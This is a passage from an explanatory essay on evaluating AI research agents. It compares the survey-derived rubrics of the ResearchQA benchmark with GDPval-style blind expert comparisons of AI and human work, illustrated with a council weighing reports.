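*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark that draws on survey articles in which experts review their own field. It has 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria per question. Some criteria come from the surveys, some from a language model's own knowledge, and others check citations.

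This takes far less time than 28 hours of work per question, and the survey's criteria were chosen without any particular AI system in mind. But the survey was written for other researchers. Reading a survey of electric buses might remind the council to ask how batteries age, but the council would still have to decide whether to care more about the cost over 15 years or about next year's budget.

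#### Comparing whole pieces of work

OpenAI took the last approach in GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of tasks from real occupations. People with experience in the occupation judge whether an AI system's work or a human professional's is better, without knowing which is which. Nobody has to decide beforehand how many points of clarity make up for a point of accuracy, and a judge can give credit for an excellent idea that no rubric would have mentioned.

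The judges still make those trade-offs privately, and two judges may choose the same report for opposite reasons. Someone also has to select the judges, the tasks and the human work used as the standard. A preference alone gives the agent little to act on in its next draft, so the judges would need to add their reasons, which soon start to resemble criteria.

A comparison also can't show whether either report is good enough. If both contain invented sources, one will still win. The council could have a program reject any report that contains invented sources, and then ask councillors to compare the rest. It would need fewer written criteria that way, but would still have to decide which councillors to ask and what to do if they disagree.
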